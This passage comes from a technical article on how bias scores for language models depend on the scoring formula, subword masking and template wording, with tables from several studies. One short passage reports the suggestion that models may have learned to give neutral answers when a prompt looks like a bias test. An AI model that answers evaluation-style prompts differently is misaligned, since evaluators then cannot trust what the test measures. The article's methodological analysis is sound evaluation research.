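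Cao and colleagues proposed the *sensitivity test* themselves. It measures how easily a model's prediction would change. They point out that the model may give a low probability both to "competent" after "Blind people are" and to "kind" after "Men are", but for different reasons. Its training data probably contains far fewer sentences about blind people than about men, so a few new examples could change the prediction about them.

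The model's last layer multiplies a matrix *W* by the vector *h* at the masked position, which gives a raw score for every token. The test finds the smallest change to *W* that would make the trait the top prediction by a margin of 1:

$$\Delta(h,t)=\min_{W'}\lVert W'-W\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (W'h)_t\ge (W'h)_{u}+1\ \text{for every other token } u$$

It then compares the change needed with the group word shown, $h_g$, with the change needed when the group word is masked, $h_0$. The minus sign makes a higher score mean a stronger link:

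$$\text{SeT}(g,t)=-\log\frac{\Delta(h_g,t)}{\Delta(h_0,t)}$$

In a simplified case with a single rival token, the smallest change is $m^2/(2\lVert h\rVert^2)$, where *m* is the trait's shortfall plus the margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and "gentle" trails the top word by 2 with the group masked and by 1 after "she is", so *m* falls from 3 to 2. If the two vectors are equally long, the ratio is 4/9 and the score is 0.81. Real cases have thousands of rivals and no known exact formula for the smallest change, so a program has to search for it step by step. Of the three scores that Cao and colleagues compared, this one agreed best with human ratings.

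### Scores for whole sentences

Another approach scores the entire sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, mask each token in turn, record the log probability of the true token, and add up the results. For a sentence *S* with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the pseudo-log-likelihood is:

$$\text{PLL}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid \text{all other tokens of } S)$$

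If the three words of "she is gentle" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, their logarithms sum to −0.69 − 0.11 − 2.30 = −3.10. To get the pseudo-perplexity, we divide this sum by the number of tokens, reverse the sign and take the exponential, which gives $e^{3.10/3}=2.8$. We call it "pseudo" because the model predicts each word using the words after it too, so the sum is not the log probability of the sentence.

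Salazar and colleagues designed the score for choosing between candidate transcriptions and translations. It is less suited to bias tests because the total for "he is gentle" includes the probability of "he", so a common group word raises the score whatever the trait is.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, deal with this by never masking the group words. They collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group, one of them more stereotyped than the other. In one of their illustrations, "John" and "his" in one sentence become "Shaniqua" and "her" in the other. "John" is probably much more common in the training text, so they add up only the words that both sentences share. If *U* is the set of shared words, the score is:

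$$\text{CPS}(S)=\sum_{w\in U}\log P(w\mid \text{all other words of } S)$$

For a simple template, this is close to the score with the trait masked. "He is gentle" and "she is gentle" share "is" and "gentle", so the difference between their scores is:

$$\bigl[\log P(\text{gentle}\mid\text{he is})-\log P(\text{gentle}\mid\text{she is})\bigr]+\bigl[\log P(\text{is}\mid\text{he … gentle})-\log P(\text{is}\mid\text{she … gentle})\bigr]$$

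The first bracket is $G'$. The second depends on how well "is" fits each sentence, which has little to do with gentleness. Longer sentences add more such terms.

StereoSet, a similar collection by Nadeem and colleagues, uses the opposite rule and scores only the words that differ. The sentences in a pair often differ in the trait, as in "My mother is very overbearing" and "My mother is very accomplished", so the scoring favors common trait words.

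Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, object to masking altogether. Removing a word takes away information that the model needs, and with several good answers available, the one in the test sentence may get a low probability for no reason connected with bias. Their *all-unmasked likelihood* gives the model the complete sentence and averages the log probability it assigns to each token in place:

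$$\text{AUL}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid S)$$

A variant, AULA, multiplies each term by the average attention the model gives that token, so that words like "the" count for less.

The model mostly copies its input, as one might expect. RoBERTa identified 99.5% of the tokens in CrowS-Pairs correctly, and BERT 82.8%. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words, these figures fell to 80.8% and 69.6%, so the predictions depend on whether the sentence makes sense. But copying leaves only small differences to measure. In one example, the stereotypical sentence says that immigrants are only good at jobs with little human contact, and the other says the same of Americans. With BERT, AULA scored the sentence about immigrants higher (−0.01 against −0.03), while the CrowS-Pairs metric scored the sentence about Americans higher (−31.72 against −33.84).

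The choice of formula also changes the overall result. These are the percentages of CrowS-Pairs in which each model preferred the more stereotyped sentence, where 50% means no consistent preference:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 65.5 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| ALBERT | 60.4 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

The differences can be larger for individual types of bias. For the 172 pairs about social class and occupation, BERT's figure falls from 58.7% to 41.9% with AUL. The first figure is about two standard errors above 50%, and the second is about two below. This is one of the most extreme of 27 such comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older scores overestimate bias, but we cannot tell from the table alone, since the newer scores might equally be underestimating it.

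Percentages like these also ignore how strong each preference is. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (Morch and Braun, 2026) therefore adds a "soft score", $100\,s_2/(s_1+s_2)$, where $s_1$ is the total for the stereotyped sentence and $s_2$ the total for the other. This score reflects the strength of the preference but compresses it. For the sentences about immigrants and Americans, the CrowS-Pairs totals differ by 2.12, which means that the product of the word probabilities is about eight times higher for one sentence than for the other. The soft score is nevertheless 48.4%, close to the 50% that equal totals would give. Reporting the difference between the two totals avoids this compression.

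The number of model runs varies even more between scoring methods than the results do. The table below gives the number needed to compare "he" and "she" on 47 one-token traits in "GROUP is TRAIT", with each distinct input run once.

| Score | Model runs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Association score, group word masked | 48 | |
| Association score, trait masked | 3 | |
| Contextualised embedding association test | 49,000 | 1,000 sentences for each word |
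| Sensitivity test | 3 | 141 separate searches for the smallest change |
| Pseudo-log-likelihood | 143 | More runs for longer sentences |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 96 | More runs for longer sentences |
| All-unmasked likelihood | 94 | |

Salazar and colleagues also trained a copy of BERT to estimate the pseudo-log-likelihood in a single run, which saves time but adds the copy's errors to the score.

### Words that the vocabulary splits

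These formulas are straightforward only for words that are single tokens. When the vocabulary splits a word, the tester has to decide which of the other pieces the model can see when it predicts each one. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that the original pseudo-log-likelihood scores such words far too high, because "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible. They compare three ways of masking the pieces $s_1,s_2,\dots$ of a word, where *C* is the rest of the sentence. The probabilities in this table are invented.

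| Masking | Formula for the word | Probabilities of the three pieces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the piece being predicted | $\sum_j\log P(s_j\mid \text{other pieces},C)$ | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | −0.26 |
| That piece and the later ones (left to right) | $\sum_j\log P(s_j\mid s_1,\dots,s_{j-1},C)$ | 0.001, 0.30, 0.95 | −8.16 |
| The whole word | $\sum_j\log P(s_j\mid C)$ | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 | −20.72 |

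An ordinary one-token word with a probability of 0.01 would score −4.61. "Souvenir" looks much more likely than that word with the original masking, but extremely unlikely when the whole word is masked, because the model then has to predict "uven" without "so" as context.

Left-to-right masking follows the chain rule of probability, $P(s_1,s_2,s_3)=P(s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1)\,P(s_3\mid s_1,s_2)$. In tests on BERT, Kauf and Ivanova found that scores from this masking tracked word frequency best and agreed best with those of GPT-2, a left-to-right model. The benefit is smaller when both sentences contain nearly the same words. On a grammar benchmark of 67,000 matched pairs, changing the masking raised the result for the smaller RoBERTa from 85.4% to 86.7%.

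In a trait test, the original masking hides associations. If the other pieces of a rare group name are visible, the model can predict the missing piece whether or not the trait is there. Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is close to 1 and the association score is close to 0, which makes the name look neutral. The same happens to a split trait word in the CrowS-Pairs score. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) still uses that formula without a correction for split words.

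Cao and colleagues found that existing programs for the association score and the embedding test used only a word's first or last piece. They used the chain rule instead for the association score. For the sensitivity test, they scored each piece separately and took the maximum. To make every piece of a word the top prediction, the last layer must change at least as much as the hardest piece requires, so the maximum is a lower bound on the change needed. They left the embedding test unchanged because it is unclear how to combine the vectors of several pieces.

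Even with the chain rule, the number of masks reveals how many pieces the missing word has, so a two-piece word and a three-piece word are scored in different masked sentences. Kaneko and Bollegala found that BERT's vocabulary split the two competing words into the same number of pieces in only 1,298 of 2,106 StereoSet pairs. Differences in splitting also make it hard to compare pseudo-perplexities between models. Salazar and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of words instead of tokens, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

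### Community names in Goa

Split words matter most for groups that the training text rarely mentions. In *AmchiBias*, Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) studied 37 groups in the Indian state of Goa, including the Tarvottis (seafarers), Mundkars (tenants) and Render (toddy tappers). They wrote 313 pairs of sentences in English and in Konkani, the local language, and tested five multilingual models. They used left-to-right masking within words because they expected the models to split many of the names.

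They also included nonsensical control sentences to check whether each model could tell meaningful text from nonsense. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype, and the share in which it preferred the meaningful sentence to the nonsensical one. Random choice would give 50% on both measures.

| Model | Stereotype, English | Stereotype, Konkani | Meaningful, English | Meaningful, Konkani |
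|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 53.4% | 50.5% | 76.4% | 43.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 61.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 62.3% | 50.2% | 94.6% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 62.3% | 49.2% | 93.0% | 91.4% |

All five models look unbiased in Konkani, but their scores do not all mean the same thing. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa could not reliably distinguish sense from nonsense, so their scores carry almost no information about stereotypes. IndicBERT-v2 could make that distinction, and Barbosa and colleagues infer that it has learned the language but not the local stereotypes.

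They also checked whether splitting names into pieces explained the results. In English, the models that split names into more pieces had lower stereotype scores (correlation −0.82). IndicBERT-v2 averaged 1.8 pieces per name, and IndicBERT-v1 averaged 2.5. But with only five models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. In Konkani, MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 split the names only slightly more than in English, yet their scores fell to chance. Splitting therefore cannot be the main reason for the difference between the languages.

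Even with left-to-right masking, a sentence about a well-known group can score higher because the group's name is common. The formula that Barbosa and colleagues give adds up the scores of all the words in the sentence, including the group's name, which Nangia and colleagues deliberately left out. This complicates one of Barbosa and colleagues' main findings, that in English MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 scored 16 and 20 percentage points higher for groups known throughout India, such as Hindus and Catholics, than for groups known only in Goa. They attribute the difference to stereotypes that the models learned from Indian text in general, but familiar names could produce some of it too.

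IndicBERT-v1 drops vowel signs when it converts Konkani text into tokens, so "Nustekar", the word for a fisherman, loses three of its five syllables. Because this happens before scoring, changing the mask or formula cannot restore them.

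## How far the score moves when the sentence is reworded

Even with the traits, group words and formula fixed, the tester still has to choose a sentence to put the words in. In several published experiments, changes as small as those between "she is gentle", "she was gentle" and "she can be described as gentle" reversed the direction of the apparent bias, even though all three sentences attribute gentleness to a woman.

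### Four rewordings of one sentence

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took the template "GROUP is TRAIT" from Kurita and colleagues and wrote four variants by hand, without searching for wordings that would change a particular model's scores. They kept the variants that a small panel of language-processing experts approved by majority vote. They then computed the association score for each trait on the smaller RoBERTa and calculated the share of traits that leaned male.

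| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| GROUP is TRAIT (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| GROUP was TRAIT | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| GROUP can be described as TRAIT | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| GROUP tends to be TRAIT; GROUP is prone to being TRAIT | about 50% and 87% | about 60% and 87% |

Seshadri and colleagues give no separate figures for these two templates, so the last row is calculated from the mean and standard deviation they report for all four variants. For positive traits the mean is 52.50%, so the two missing figures must add up to 4 × 52.50 − 66.52 − 6.09 = 137.39. The standard deviation is 34.52 points, which means the two figures are about 37 points apart, but we can't tell which belongs to which template.

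A tester would report that RoBERTa links most traits with women if the sentence were in the present tense, but would report a link with men if it were in the past tense. One of the variants in the last row shows no lean for positive traits. Scores across the five wordings span 81 points. Kurita and colleagues found that about 80% of traits leaned male in BERT, 58 points above the figure for RoBERTa with the original template. The word lists may not match exactly, but rewording the sentence seems to matter at least as much as switching models.

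Seshadri and colleagues summarize the result for negative traits as a 162% increase, which is easy to misread as growth in bias. It is growth in the share of traits that lean male:

$$\frac{55.27-21.10}{21.10}=1.62$$

If we treat 50% as parity, the original template scored 28.9 points below it. The four variants lie about 21, 47, 10 and 37 points from 50%, which is also 28.9 points on average, but in different directions. Their average score, 5.3 points above 50%, is therefore misleading too, because it makes them look less lopsided than the original.

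In the three templates with published figures, the positive and negative traits are within five points of each other. Changing the wording seems to move the whole list of traits together.

The variants are arguably not true paraphrases. A sentence in the past tense may be about someone who has died, and "prone to" usually introduces something bad, so "she is prone to being kind" is odd. Seshadri and colleagues accept this and ask only that a variant convey something similar. Still, these differences don't obviously explain why kindness would switch from women to men. A more serious limitation is that the share of traits leaning male depends only on the sign of each gap. If many gaps were close to zero, a small shift would flip them all, and we can't tell whether this happened without the mean gaps.

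### Templates with and without the word "personality"

Shrestha and colleagues report gaps instead of signs, and their results depend similarly on wording. Two of their six templates, which they call indirect, are plain descriptions: "my father is a cautious person" and "my mother is cautious". The other four, the direct templates, contain the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality" and "people admire him because of his cautious personality". The table shows the gaps for BERT-large, where positive numbers mean a link with men. The last two columns are plain averages, calculated here from the first two.

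| Dimension | Indirect | Direct | All six, as reported | Average of 4 direct, 2 indirect | Average of 2 direct, 4 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| Order | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Resourcefulness | 2.06 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Extroversion | 1.60 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
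| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.76 |
| Openness | 1.69 | −0.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1.05 |

A gap of 2.49 for empathy means that the trait multiplies the odds of a male word by about 12. A gap of 0.07 means that it multiplies them by 1.07, which is almost no change. The reported overall gap, 0.99, describes neither kind of sentence. It is close to what we get by averaging four direct templates and two indirect ones:

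$$\frac{4\times 0.07+2\times 2.49}{6}=0.88$$

For every dimension, this plain average comes within about 0.11 of the reported figure. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because the regression behind the reported figures gives some sentences more weight than others. If the researchers had written four indirect templates and two direct ones, the same arithmetic would give an empathy gap of 1.68. The reported figure therefore depends on how many templates of each kind they happened to write. The choice of template also matters much more here than the choice of group words, which changed the empathy gap from 0.99 to 0.39.

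The wording also changes whether the test finds bias. With the direct templates, gender accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in scores, and less for most dimensions, which Shrestha and colleagues treat as no bias. With the indirect templates, it accounts for 2% to 10%. They conclude that the direct templates fail to detect bias and weaken the full set. This assumes that the bias exists and that the indirect templates measure it correctly, but those templates could equally be exaggerating it. Each kind of template has an advantage. The word "personality" helps with ambiguous words such as "clean", while "she is kind" is a far more common sort of sentence than "she possesses a kind personality".

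We also can't be sure that the word "personality" is responsible, because the direct templates differ in other ways too. They are longer, and three of the four need a second mask for a pronoun such as "his". One of them is about being admired, and another is about being valued at work. A cleaner experiment would compare "she is a kind person" with "she has a kind personality" and change nothing else.

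Some results change less when the set of templates changes. In a separate experiment on RoBERTa-large, Shrestha and colleagues left out the templates about admiration and work, which reduced the direct templates from four to two. If RoBERTa-large behaved like BERT-large, this should have moved the gaps noticeably. In BERT-large, an equal mix of direct and indirect templates would give an empathy gap of about 1.28 instead of 0.88. In RoBERTa-large, the largest change in any of the nine gaps was 0.18 (empathy went from −0.70 to −0.52), and all nine stayed on the female side. But they published separate results for direct and indirect templates only for BERT-large, so we don't know how much the two differ in the other six models they tested.

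### Templates meant to have no content

Some testers try to avoid the problem by using *semantically bleached* templates, which are sentences that carry almost no meaning, such as "this is the …" or "the … is here". The idea is that these sentences can't affect the result, so they should all give the same score.

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested whether different sentence templates give consistent bias scores. They used an older test that compares the model's vectors for gendered words and professions. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions from a list of jobs stereotyped as female and another 20 from a list stereotyped as male, and scored the sets with each template. If two templates measure the same bias, a set that scores high with one should score high with the other. Instead, the correlations between templates were often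 very weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the …" and "the … is there" had a slightly negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words.

They also measured how far each template changes the model's predictions for the empty slot, compared with "this is the …". The measure is relative entropy, where $P_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ in template $i$ and $P_1(w)$ its probability in "this is the …":

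$$D=\sum_w P_i(w)\log\frac{P_i(w)}{P_1(w)}$$

A value of 0 means that the two templates give identical predictions. The table shows the values when the sum covers only gendered words.

| Template | Distance from "this is the …" |
|---|---|
| That is the … | 0.05 |
| Here is the … | 0.13 |
| The … is here | 0.22 |
| The … is a MASK | 0.83 |
| The … is a nurse with superior technical skills | 0.72 |
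| The … is an engineer | 1.49 |

Delobelle and colleagues included the last two as examples of sentences that do have content. Yet "the … is a MASK", which Kurita and colleagues used as a neutral frame, is further from the baseline than the sentence about the nurse. A trait-rating test takes its prior from a sentence very similar to this frame, so that sentence may not be neutral about gender either.

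The correlations are weaker evidence about trait ratings. Random sets of ten professions may differ little in bias, in which case even two good measures would correlate poorly. The worst results also came from a vector that summarizes the whole sentence and so reflects the template. When Delobelle and colleagues used the vector of the inserted word instead, the templates agreed better. They advise against vector-based tests and suggest probability-based ones, including the association score. But they did not compare templates for that score, and the results for RoBERTa and BERT-large suggest that it has the same problem.

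### Real sentences instead of templates

Another possible remedy is to use sentences that people wrote. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, collected Wikipedia sentences about 893 professions and cut each one off where a pronoun could follow, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". These prompts averaged 16 words, while the comparison templates, such as "The silversmith said that", averaged 4. The researchers tested GPT-2, a left-to-right model, and measured the difference between the probabilities it gave to "he" and "she".

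| Version of GPT-2 | Wikipedia sentences | Templates | Templates with "person" instead of the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.051 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Medium | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| Large | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.131 |

The templates produced differences about three to five times as large as the Wikipedia sentences did. Most of the difference in the templates had little to do with professions, because 56% to 77% of it remained when the researchers replaced the profession with "person". A tester who attributed the whole difference to stereotypes about silversmiths or tailors would mostly be measuring how GPT-2 continues any sentence of that form. The prior in the association score is meant to remove this effect, but it has to be right for each new wording.

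Alnegheimish and colleagues also list results for 17 individual templates. The difference ranges from 0.006 for "The … wanted that" to 0.266 for "The … drove because", and they conclude that the choice of verb and conjunction matters a great deal. Part of this range comes from their measure, however. After "wanted that", neither pronoun is likely, so the difference between them has to be small, although "he" is still about twice as probable as "she". The verb "yelled" appears with both conjunctions:

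| Template | Probability of "he" minus "she" | Probability of "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|
| The … yelled that | 0.100 | 2.27 |
| The … yelled because | 0.136 | 2.18 |

The template with "because" looks more biased if we subtract and slightly less biased if we divide. Across all 17 templates, those ending in "because" have an average difference of 0.167, compared with 0.064 for those ending in "that". Their average ratios are much closer, at 2.5 and 2.3. A trait-rating test works with ratios, so it avoids this distortion, but the wording still makes the ratios range from 1.5 for "cried because" to 4.0 for "drove because".

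The same problem makes it harder to say that Wikipedia sentences reveal less bias. The annotators preferred to end the prompts with "where", which many words other than a pronoun can follow. That would shrink the difference whatever the model had learned. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against calling either kind of prompt more accurate. With real sentences, the tester no longer makes the arbitrary choice of a frame, but someone still has to decide where to cut each sentence and how to end it.

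### Models adapted to a task

Rewording can also change the result when a model classifies text instead of filling gaps. Seshadri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and compared its output for sentences about men and women, such as "The situation makes her feel angry". They wrote 40 rewordings of seven templates, and 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. A statistically significant difference between the sexes disappeared in nine cases, appeared in three, and reversed direction in one.

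The reversal was larger in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A doctor bought a bagel", a model should answer "neutral" for both "A man bought a bagel" and "A woman bought a bagel", since either may or may not be true. With the original template, RoBERTa gave the neutral answer 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. With both sentences in the passive voice ("A bagel was bought by a doctor"), it gave the neutral answer 17.5 points more often for female words.

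In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested whether such changes also affect comparisons between models. In the inference test, they negated the verbs, so that the doctor and the man "did not buy" the bagel, which leaves "neutral" as the correct answer. The measured bias of one model, built on an older system called ELMo, fell from 41.64 to 13.40, enough to change its rank relative to RoBERTa. Rankings also switched in a test of which person a pronoun refers to. SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when the researchers added a harmless clause, such as "who just returned from the beach", after the second person mentioned.

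Selvam and colleagues suggest that the score changes because the test counts tendencies unrelated to stereotypes as gender bias. For example, a model may tend to link "she" to the nearest noun, or "he" to the object of a particular verb. They also found that the same edit could raise one model's measured bias and lower another's, so testers cannot apply a standard correction for, say, the past tense to every model.

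### Whether generative models are steadier

Today's generative models were trained on far more text than BERT or RoBERTa and can follow instructions, so we might expect their answers to stay the same when a question is reworded.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five phrasings of the question. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Because generative models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same, the paper also compared three phrasings with three identical repeats on a smaller set. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with rewording and 6.3% without, so more than half of the changes seen with rewording would have occurred anyway. The difference is 4.25 points, with a 95% interval from about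 1 to 7.5 points.

A model's overall score, the share of stereotypes it endorsed, varied with the phrasing by 5 points for the steadiest model (GPT-OSS 20B) and 14 points for the least steady (LLaMA-3 70B). The models ranked in nearly the same order under four of the five phrasings, but the fifth reversed the order of 4 of the 28 pairs of models.

A range of 5 to 14 points is much smaller than the 81 points for RoBERTa, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Gan's team reworded a yes-or-no question and left the stereotyped statement unchanged, whereas Seshadri's team changed the sentence whose probabilities they measured. When Gan's team changed the task, for example from agreeing with a statement to choosing between two sentences, 9 of the 28 pairs of models switched order at least once.

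*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) uses a test more like the trait-rating test. It studies *decision models*, which, like masked models, give probabilities for a set of possible answers and do not write text. Two commercial decision models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, rated the average intelligence of residents at 500 locations around the world. The paper correlates these ratings with infant mortality, a stand-in for poverty, so a negative correlation means that people in poorer places tended to get lower ratings. Brackets show the share of questions that GPT-6 Luna answered; Jev-1.14 answered all of them.

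| Wording | GPT-6 Luna, map coordinates | GPT-6 Luna, place names | Jev-1.14, map coordinates | Jev-1.14, place names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 (90%) | −0.62 (88%) | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 (96%) | −0.42 (79%) | −0.75 | −0.89 |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 (100%) | −0.60 (92%) | −0.73 | −0.83 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 (83%) | −0.31 (83%) | −0.72 | −0.86 |
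| Reversed scale | −0.49 (39%) | −0.01 (64%) | −0.76 | −0.87 |

GPT-6 Luna's correlation was weaker in six of the eight reworded tests than with the original wording (top row), and almost disappeared in one. The original wording had been public for some time, so a developer could have trained a model to look unbiased on that wording alone, but then the correlation would have been weakest there. The model's refusals changed even more than its correlation. With map coordinates, reversing the scale so that 0 meant the highest intelligence raised refusals from 10% to 61%, while the correlation among the answered questions stayed about the same.

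Jev-1.14 looks very steady, but only because a correlation ignores how far apart the ratings are. With place names, the average distance of its ratings from their mean was 0.70 with the original wording, 0.33 with the reversed scale and 0.95 with the scale from 1 to 5. Wongso and colleagues use a bias score that combines the correlation $\rho$ with this average distance, MAD, and the share of questions answered, $\alpha$:

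$$B=\rho\times\text{MAD}\times\alpha^2$$

The formula gives these figures a score of −0.63 for the original wording, −0.29 for the reversed scale and −0.82 for the scale from 1 to 5. Some of the increase on the shorter scale comes from its coarser steps, each equal to about 2.5 points on the original scale. The model ranks the places in nearly the same order each time, yet the size of the score almost triples from −0.29 to −0.82. The formula also gives models better scores for refusing to answer. For GPT-6 Luna with coordinates, the fall in the answer rate from 90% to 39% would by itself cut the score to less than a fifth of its size.

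Wording can also reveal that a question is about gender. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models with descriptions of people's physical features, such as long hair or a moustache. One prompt begins "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", and another version replaces "word" with "gendered pronoun". They also varied whether the prompt contained an explicit instruction. They measured how much probability moved among "he", "she" and "they", on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). For most models the average was around 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. The shift was consistently away from "he" and toward "they".

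These changes are larger than a paraphrase, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different request from asking for a "word". The result still matters because many published tests mention gender openly. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two earlier tests, the bias scores shifted and in some cases changed direction. They suggest that models may have learned to associate the style of a bias test with neutral answers, and stress that this doesn't require a model to be aware of being tested.

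Using more wordings makes the overall score more reliable, even when individual wordings give different scores. Gan and colleagues tested how closely 200 responses per model could reproduce the overall score from a large set of responses to 360 templates. When all 200 responses came from one template, the result was off by 10.6 points on average. The average error was 6.3 points with four types of template, 3.8 with nine types, and 1.9 when the responses were spread at random over all the templates. Bias tests of masked models commonly use two to five templates, according to Shrestha and colleagues. The templates in Gan's study also varied the task, the tone and the role assigned to the model, so plain paraphrases would probably produce smaller errors.

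## Why small changes of wording move the score

Changing "is" to "was" gives every trait in the list a new baseline at the same time. This shared baseline is probably the main reason results vary so much between wordings. This explanation is an inference from the formula and published figures; neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues propose it.

### One baseline for every trait

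For "he" and "she", we can write the gap for a trait *t* as the difference between two log odds:

$$G(t)=L(t)-L_0$$

$L(t)$ is the log odds of "he" against "she" with the trait shown, and $L_0$ is the same with the trait masked. $L_0$ depends on the template but not on the trait. If a rewording lowers $L_0$ by 0.3 and changes nothing else, every gap $L(t) - L_0$ rises by 0.3, whether the trait is "gentle" or "bold".

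In this invented example, the rewordings change only the prior:

| Trait | Log odds, trait shown | Gap if $L_0$ = 0.90 | Gap if $L_0$ = 0.55 | Gap if $L_0$ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| kind | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| calm | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| curious | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| bold | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Traits leaning male | | 0% | 60% | 100% |

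The three priors correspond to odds of about 2.5, 1.7 and 1.3 to 1 in favour of "he". That modest change, in a sentence with almost no content, takes the result from 0% to 100%. Yet "bold" is 0.40 further toward men than "gentle" in all three columns, so what the model has learned about the traits relative to one another does not change.

In practice, a rewording also changes the odds with the trait shown. If these odds change by the same amount as the prior, the gaps don't change. The offset is the part that all the traits share and that the prior does not cancel.

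### Positive and negative traits move together

In the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, changing "is" to "was" raised the share leaning male by 45 points for positive traits and by 50 for negative ones. We would expect this similar rise if rewording mainly changes the offset. If it changed how favourably the model portrays men, positive traits such as "kind" and negative traits such as "cruel" should have moved in opposite directions.

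If the gaps follow a bell curve whose width stays the same, changing "is" to "was" shifts the curve by an estimated 1.2 standard deviations for positive traits and 1.4 for negative ones. Changing "can be described as" to "was", the two most extreme templates with published figures, shifts it by 2.0 and 2.5 standard deviations, respectively. If the standard deviation within a template were 0.3, these larger shifts would only about double the odds of "he".

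A stricter test would follow individual traits across templates. If changing the template only shifts every trait's gap by the same amount, the traits should keep the same order, from most male to most female. Seshadri and colleagues published only the shares, which don't show whether the order changes.

The BERT-large gaps reported by Shrestha and colleagues allow a partial check. The gap is higher with the indirect templates than with the direct ones on all nine dimensions, by 1.76 on average. But the difference ranges from 0.73 for conscientiousness to 2.42 for empathy, so a single offset describes much of the change but not all of it.

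### Adding negative traits with the sign reversed

The second piece of evidence is that most of RoBERTa-large's gaps toward women nearly vanished when Shrestha and colleagues added the negative words with their scores reversed. The last column below is a calculation from their figures that assumes positive and negative words count equally.

| Dimension | Positive words | Positive and reversed negative words | Implied gap for negative words |
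|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.52 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Order | −0.23 | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Resourcefulness | −0.75 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| Serenity | −1.00 | −0.08 | −0.84 |
| Extroversion | −0.76 | −0.07 | −0.62 |
| Agreeableness | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.70 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Emotional stability | −0.17 | 0.19 | −0.55 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 | −0.40 |

With equal weights, the combined gap *C* is half the difference between the positive gap *P* and the negative gap *N*:

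$$C=\frac{P-N}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=P-2C$$

For serenity, *N* is −1.00 + 0.16 = −0.84. By this calculation, RoBERTa-large links both words like "patient" and "merciful" and words like "impatient" and "merciless" more closely with women than with men. The same is true of every dimension except resourcefulness. An offset would produce this pattern, because reversing half the scores cancels whatever the positive and negative words have in common.

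However, the average of *P* and *N*, which is the part they have in common, ranges from −0.33 for order to −0.92 for serenity, even though the templates are the same. Part of this average may come from the subject matter. "Patient" and "impatient" probably occur in similar texts, so a model could link women with the topic of patience, whichever word the sentence uses.

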